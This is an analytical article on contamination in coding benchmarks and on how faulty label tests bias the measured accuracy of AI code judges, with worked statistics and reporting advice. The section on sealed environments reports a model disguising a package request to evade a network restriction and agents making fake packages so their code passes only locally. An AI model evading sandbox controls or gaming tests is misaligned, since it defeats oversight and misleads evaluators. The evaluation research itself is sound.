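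Private code stays useful for testing longer than public code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has a public set from 11 projects, a held-out set from 12 and a commercial set from 18 private projects owned by startups. The projects in the first two sets use copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them under the same terms. This may discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. But the licenses don't stop an agent from reading the code online, and Cursor's audit found extensive copying on the public tasks. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder signs that models remembered the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete official fix.

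In an early comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro*, the best models solved under 45% of the public tasks and under 20% of the private ones. Contamination could explain part of that gap, but the private tasks may also be harder, so the gap doesn't measure contamination unless the two sets are matched for difficulty.

Sealing the environment takes more than removing web tools. Dan and colleagues allowed each agent to connect only to its own model and removed the official fix from the Git history. Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to get around the network restriction by disguising a request for a software package as traffic to the model, but the system blocked it. A few agents that couldn't download a package made a fake one outside their patch. Their programs passed in the original workspace but failed when the researchers applied only the patch to a clean copy of the code.

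Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark. It couldn't have looked up the fixes, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that it could have remembered some of them, since the public fixes are older than the models tested.

Another approach is to fail runs after the fact if the agent may have looked up the fix. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) banned web access and marked any successful run as failed if the agent had used `git log` or `git show`. This rule is simple, but it can penalize an agent that looked at harmless history and miss one that found the fix with another command. It also creates a problem for experiments on judging, because a copied fix can still be correct, and accepting a correct fix shouldn't count as a false acceptance. Experimenters should exclude copied fixes or analyze them separately.

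Rewriting the tasks targets memory more directly. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues in SWE-bench Verified tasks, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of the code near the bug. They kept the bugs and the behavior that the tests checked. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
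|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the issue had little effect, so paraphrasing a benchmark's descriptions probably does little to protect it on its own. Changing the names had a larger effect. In one Django task, one of the tested models, possibly GPT-5.4-mini, took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the altered version, but submitted the same patch both times.

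These drops reflect more than the loss of memorized answers. Changing Django's names also keeps a model from using its general knowledge of Django, which is a legitimate skill, and the new names may be less informative. To check whether the changes made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them with or without the changes.

That is reassuring, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. A drop proportional to the one on the older tasks would have been about four or five tasks, which could be hard to detect in a sample this small. Some of the newer tasks may also come from projects the model knew less well, so it had less familiarity to lose.

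Experimenters could also use this method to help test judges, by showing a judge the same patches with original and altered names and comparing its false acceptance and false rejection rates. Adding tasks newer than the judge would help separate the effect of memory from the effect of unfamiliar names.

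## How do errors in the tests change the measured accuracy of a judge?

Even when a judge has never seen a task before, its measured accuracy can be misleading if the tests label some programs incorrectly. The size of the error depends on how often the tests are wrong and whether the judge tends to be wrong about the same programs.

### When the errors are independent

In the simplest case, five numbers determine the judge's measured accuracy. "Label tests" here means the tests that are hidden from the judge and set the label.

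| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of programs that are really correct | 0.6 |
| s | Chance that a correct program passes the label tests | 0.95 |
| r | Chance that a wrong program fails the label tests | 0.8 |
| a | Share of correct programs that the judge accepts | 0.9 |
| b | Share of wrong programs that the judge accepts | 0.3 |

Out of 1,000 programs, 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. The judge accepts 540 of the correct ones and rejects 280 of the wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 82%.

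The experimenter can't see the judge's true accuracy, only how often its verdict matches the label the tests assign. The verdict and label match when the judge and the tests are both right about a program, and also when both are wrong. The judge therefore gets credit for a mistake when it accepts a wrong program that passes the tests or rejects a correct program that fails them.

The errors are independent given the truth if the judge accepts 90% of correct programs whether or not they pass the label tests, and 30% of wrong programs whether or not they pass. The chance of each kind of match is then a simple product, such as sa for a correct program that passes and gets accepted. Adding the two kinds of match for correct programs, doing the same for wrong programs, and weighting each sum by its share of the sample gives:

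measured accuracy = p[sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)] + (1 − p)[r(1 − b) + (1 − r)b]

| Programs | Number | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Verdicts that match the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, pass the label tests | 570 | 513 | 57 | 513 |
| Correct, fail the label tests | 30 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong, fail the label tests | 320 | 96 | 224 | 224 |
| Wrong, pass the label tests | 80 | 24 | 56 | 24 |

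The matches add up to 764, so the judge's measured accuracy is 76.4%, almost 6 points too low.

The tests mislabel 110 programs, so even a perfect judge would score only 89%. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that no judge can have a higher expected score, provided that the errors are independent and that both correct and wrong programs are more likely to get the right label than the wrong one.

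The judge's measured error rates are also higher than its true error rates. The judge accepts 123 of the 350 programs labeled incorrect, so its measured false acceptance rate is 35% instead of 30%. Its measured false rejection rate is 17% instead of 10%.

These rates depend on how many programs are correct only because the labels are faulty. If 900 of the 1,000 programs were correct, 125 would be labeled incorrect, but 45 of those would be correct programs that failed the tests. The same judge would then have a measured false acceptance rate of 52%. As writers improve, correct programs make up a larger share of those labeled incorrect, and a judge that rightly accepts them gets a higher measured false acceptance rate.

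Medical researchers face this problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. Guidance from the FDA, the U.S. agency that regulates medical tests, gives an invented example with 220 people. The new test is positive for 91% of the people who test positive on the old one. Quadrupling the number of healthy people lowers this figure to 77%, although neither test has changed.

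### When the judge and the tests make the same mistakes

The judge and the label disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. This gives a shorter formula for measured accuracy, which holds whether or not the errors are independent:

measured accuracy = 100% − judge's error rate − tests' error rate + 2 × share of programs that both get wrong

In the example, the measured accuracy is 100 − 18 − 11 + (2 × 2.7), or 76.4%. If the judge still accepts 120 wrong programs, but they include all 80 that pass the label tests and only 40 of the other 320, its true accuracy is still 82%. The share of programs that both the judge and the label tests get wrong rises from 2.7% to 8.3%, so the judge's measured accuracy rises to 87.6%. Its measured false acceptance rate falls to 19%, although the true rate is still 30%.

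With the same error rates, measured accuracy could range from 71%, if the judge and the tests never got the same program wrong, to 93%, if the judge was wrong about every program the tests mislabeled. A score above 89% would be a sign of shared errors, but a score of 87.6% is not.

In RVL-CDIP, a benchmark in which models sort document pages into categories, about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). Yet one model scores 98.8%. Even if it disagreed only with wrong labels, it would still reproduce almost nine in ten of the wrong labels. It may have learned some of them in training, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

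Shared errors are likely in code too, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to spot. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts how experiments in the 1980s found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently, which later theory traced to difficult inputs. Campos (2026) found the same for language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Programs by twelve models on 224 problems failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Majority votes among three programs achieved only 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given.

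Zietsman (2026) gives a small example of how bugs differ in difficulty. Claude reviewed a leap-year function that lacked the century rule and found the bug in all five attempts. In a later test, none of the four models noticed a broken rule about medical diagnosis codes. Someone writing tests for the code with that rule could easily have missed it too.

A judge's errors may overlap more with errors in the label tests when a model writes those tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by models tend to reflect the models' patterns of error. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that models asked to write tests after faulty code often repeat its faults in the tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. A more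 accurate judge could therefore share more of its remaining errors with the tests.

Overly strict tests probably cause less overlap between the tests' errors and the judge's. A judge given only the task description has no reason to reject a correct program for lacking a helper function that the description doesn't mention, though a judge that has memorized the official fix might reject it.

### Comparing two forms of assistance

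Suppose a critic helps the original judge reduce b from 0.3 to 0.2, so the judge rejects 40 more wrong programs and its true accuracy rises by 4 points. If the errors are independent, 32 of those programs fail the label tests and 8 pass them. The judge gains 32 matches with the labels and loses 8, so its measured accuracy rises by only 2.4 points.

Suppose a different assistant raises a from 0.9 to 0.95, so that the judge accepts 30 more correct programs. True accuracy rises by 3 points and measured accuracy by 2.7. The critic is better, but this assistant scores higher because these tests are more reliable on correct programs than on wrong ones. Under independence, a perfect judge still scores highest, but two imperfect judges can be ranked in the wrong order.

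Shared errors can make a helpful critic look harmful. The table starts with the judge that accepts all 80 wrong programs that pass the label tests, then adds a critic that helps it reject 40 more wrong programs.

| What the critic helps the judge reject | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82% | 87.6% |
| 40 wrong programs that fail the label tests | 86% | 91.6% |
| 40 wrong programs that pass the label tests | 86% | 83.6% |

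The two critics help the judge equally, but their measured effects differ by 8 points. The critic in the last row is arguably more useful in practice because it finds errors that the test suite misses, but an experimenter who relied on the labels would discard it.

### After visible tests have removed the easy errors

Suppose tests visible to the writer remove 300 of the 400 wrong programs and none of the 600 correct ones before the judge sees any. A judge that accepts all 700 remaining programs has a true accuracy of 86%, since 600 of them are correct.

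Even if the original judge still accepted 30% of the wrong programs, its accuracy would be 87%, only slightly better than accepting every program. But the remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and if the judge accepts more than 40% of the wrong programs, it does worse than accepting every program.

Removing programs can also make the labels less reliable. If the visible tests are part of the label suite, the 80 wrong programs that pass the whole suite remain after filtering. They make up 80 of the 100 wrong programs left, so r falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

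| Judge | True accuracy after filtering | Measured accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 84% |
| Accepts everything | 86% | 93% |

Accepting everything now scores higher than perfect judgment. This is consistent with the theorem, because most wrong programs in the filtered sample are labeled correct. To avoid this, the label tests need to catch many of the errors that the filter misses, as strengthened tests are meant to do.

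The share of accepted programs that are correct shows more clearly how much a review helps after such a filter. Shen and colleagues estimate that 83.3% of Django patches that pass the original tests are correct before any review. Among the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 accepts, the share would be 87.5% at low effort and 91.2% at high effort. If half the incoming patches were wrong, the shares would be 58.4% and 67.5%. These estimates use the study's corrected labels for the judge's error rates and the strengthened tests for the share of wrong patches, so errors in the labels or the tests carry over to the estimates.

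### Correcting the score

If s and r are known and the errors are independent, the judge's true error rates can be calculated from the measured results. In the original example, the judge accepts 660 programs, and 123 of them fail the label tests. Let x be the number of accepted programs that are correct. Then 5% of those x programs should fail, along with 80% of the others:

0.05x + 0.8(660 − x) = 123

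This gives x = 540. The label tests passed 650 of the 1,000 programs, which is possible only if 600 programs were correct and 400 were wrong. The judge therefore accepted 540 of the 600 correct programs and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, which recovers the true values of a and b.

The same calculation gives a wrong result when the judge and the label tests share errors. If the judge accepts all 80 wrong programs that pass the label tests, only 67 accepted programs fail those tests. The equation then gives 615 accepted correct programs, which the experimenter can recognize as an error because only 600 correct programs exist.

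When the judge's errors overlap less with the tests' errors, the corrected accuracy can be wrong but still look plausible. If the judge accepts 50 of the 80 wrong programs that pass the tests and 70 of the 320 that fail, its measured accuracy is 81.6%, close to the true 82%. The correction raises it to 88.9%.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested two such corrections in simulations of medical tests. The method that uses the algebra above worked well when errors were independent, but both methods failed when errors were substantially correlated. That method could also give impossible results when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people had the disease. The equivalent for code is a very weak or very strong writer, such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 99.4% on the revised SWE-Bench Pro.

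The choice of correction method can greatly change the estimate. In one reanalyzed clinical dataset, a test appeared to catch 65% of cases before correction, but 89% after correction with the better method and 50% with the other.

The values of s and r also have to be estimated. One way to estimate r is to run the label tests on programs known to be wrong. Gozel's tests caught 15 out of 16 such programs, which would give an r of 0.94, though models' own mistakes may be harder to catch than inserted bugs. Running these programs also showed that, on one task, only the visible tests checked how programs handled errors, so Gozel repaired the hidden suite and ran the broken programs again.

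An estimate for one writer may not apply to another. A writer trained to pass a particular suite will probably produce more wrong programs that pass it, which lowers r. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem with judges of exam answers. One measure of a judge's skill is a − b, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. On math questions, one judge scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on another's. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them, a comparison in biology favored the wrong model with high confidence.

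Similar algebra can correct a writer's score when the judge supplies the labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an example with the same two error rates as the judge here. Such a judge overrates any writer that is right less than 75% of the time and underrates any writer that is right more often than that. It accepts 66% of the 1,000 programs, though only 60% are correct. Subtracting b from the score and dividing by a − b gives (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.6.

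Even with unlimited programs, estimating a and b takes many reliable labels. For a judge like this one that accepts 30% of programs, Lee and colleagues calculate that a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labeled examples.

When s and r are uncertain, experimenters can try several values. Shen and colleagues calculated that if 20% of the patches labeled wrong were actually correct, and the judge accepted them as often as other correct patches, the false acceptance rate of Opus 5.5 at high effort would fall from 45% to 33%. They note that this calculation accounts for random label errors but not for tests that are systematically too strict.

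When no reliable labels exist, latent class models can instead estimate the truth from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests or judges. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different error rates, so it recommends reporting a range of results. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) adds that all the tests must measure the same underlying condition. That is doubtful for code if the judge checks a patch against the issue while the tests check it against details of the developers' fix.

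A simpler and more cautious option is to report bounds on true accuracy, which can't differ from measured accuracy by more than the share of wrong labels. If 11% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 87.6% means a true accuracy between 76.6% and 98.6%. The range is wide, but it holds even if the errors aren't independent.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements inflates accuracy

Rechecking only the labels that differ from the judge's verdicts can raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it, because a verdict that matches a wrong label still counts as correct.

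In the FDA's example, the new and old tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A perfect recheck of the other nine finds that the new test was right about eight. Correcting the old test's results for those eight raises the agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people they agreed on, so the new test's true accuracy is 96.4%.

The table shows the same procedure with the two versions of the judge.

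| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Measured accuracy | 76.4% | 87.6% |
| After a perfect recheck of disagreements | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| After deciding each disagreement by coin flip | 88.2% | 93.8% |

The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Here the coin flip produces higher scores than the perfect recheck because it marks more of the judge's mistakes as correct.

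The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the matches as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops a way to analyze such a sample without assuming that errors are independent. In the shared-error example, a perfect recheck of the 124 disagreements leaves 903 apparent successes. If the experimenter also rechecks 100 of the 876 matches, about 9 or 10 will typically be shared mistakes. That suggests about 83 shared mistakes among all the matches, and subtracting them from 903 gives the true count of 820.

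A sample of 100 programs has a margin of error of about 5 points. The experimenter could reduce that margin by sampling mostly from programs that both the judge and the tests approved, since 80 of the 83 shared mistakes are among them.

The recheck also needs to be more reliable than the original labels, and a vote by several models may not be reliable enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten model judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the researchers ignored the judges' shared errors.

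### What to report

Readers can't check for any of these problems from accuracy alone. The table lists the figures they need, with values from the shared-error example.

| Figure | Example | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Both error rates, with counts | Accepted 67 of 350 programs labeled incorrect; rejected 57 of 650 labeled correct | Whether the judge is too lenient or too strict |
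| Share of correct programs, before and after any filter | 65% by label, about 60% after the audit; no filter | How well a judge that accepts everything would score |
| Who could see, run or change which tests | Label tests hidden from the writer and the judge | Whether either could have copied the label or gamed the tests |
| Audited sample of labels | All 124 disagreements and 100 random matches | How many labels are wrong, and how often the judge shares the error |

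The FDA also recommends reporting confidence intervals and the full table comparing verdicts with labels. When the reference is imperfect, the FDA prefers the word "agreement" to terms that imply known accuracy. For code, "agreed with 87.6% of the test labels" would be more precise than "was 87.6% accurate".

Researchers should also report how they counted unusable verdicts. In Shen and colleagues' study, Sonnet 5.5 gave 10 unusable verdicts and Haiku 5.5 gave 5. The researchers counted these as rejections, which raises a judge's measured accuracy on wrong patches and lowers it on correct ones. Counting them as acceptances instead did not change any of the study's conclusions about its hypotheses.
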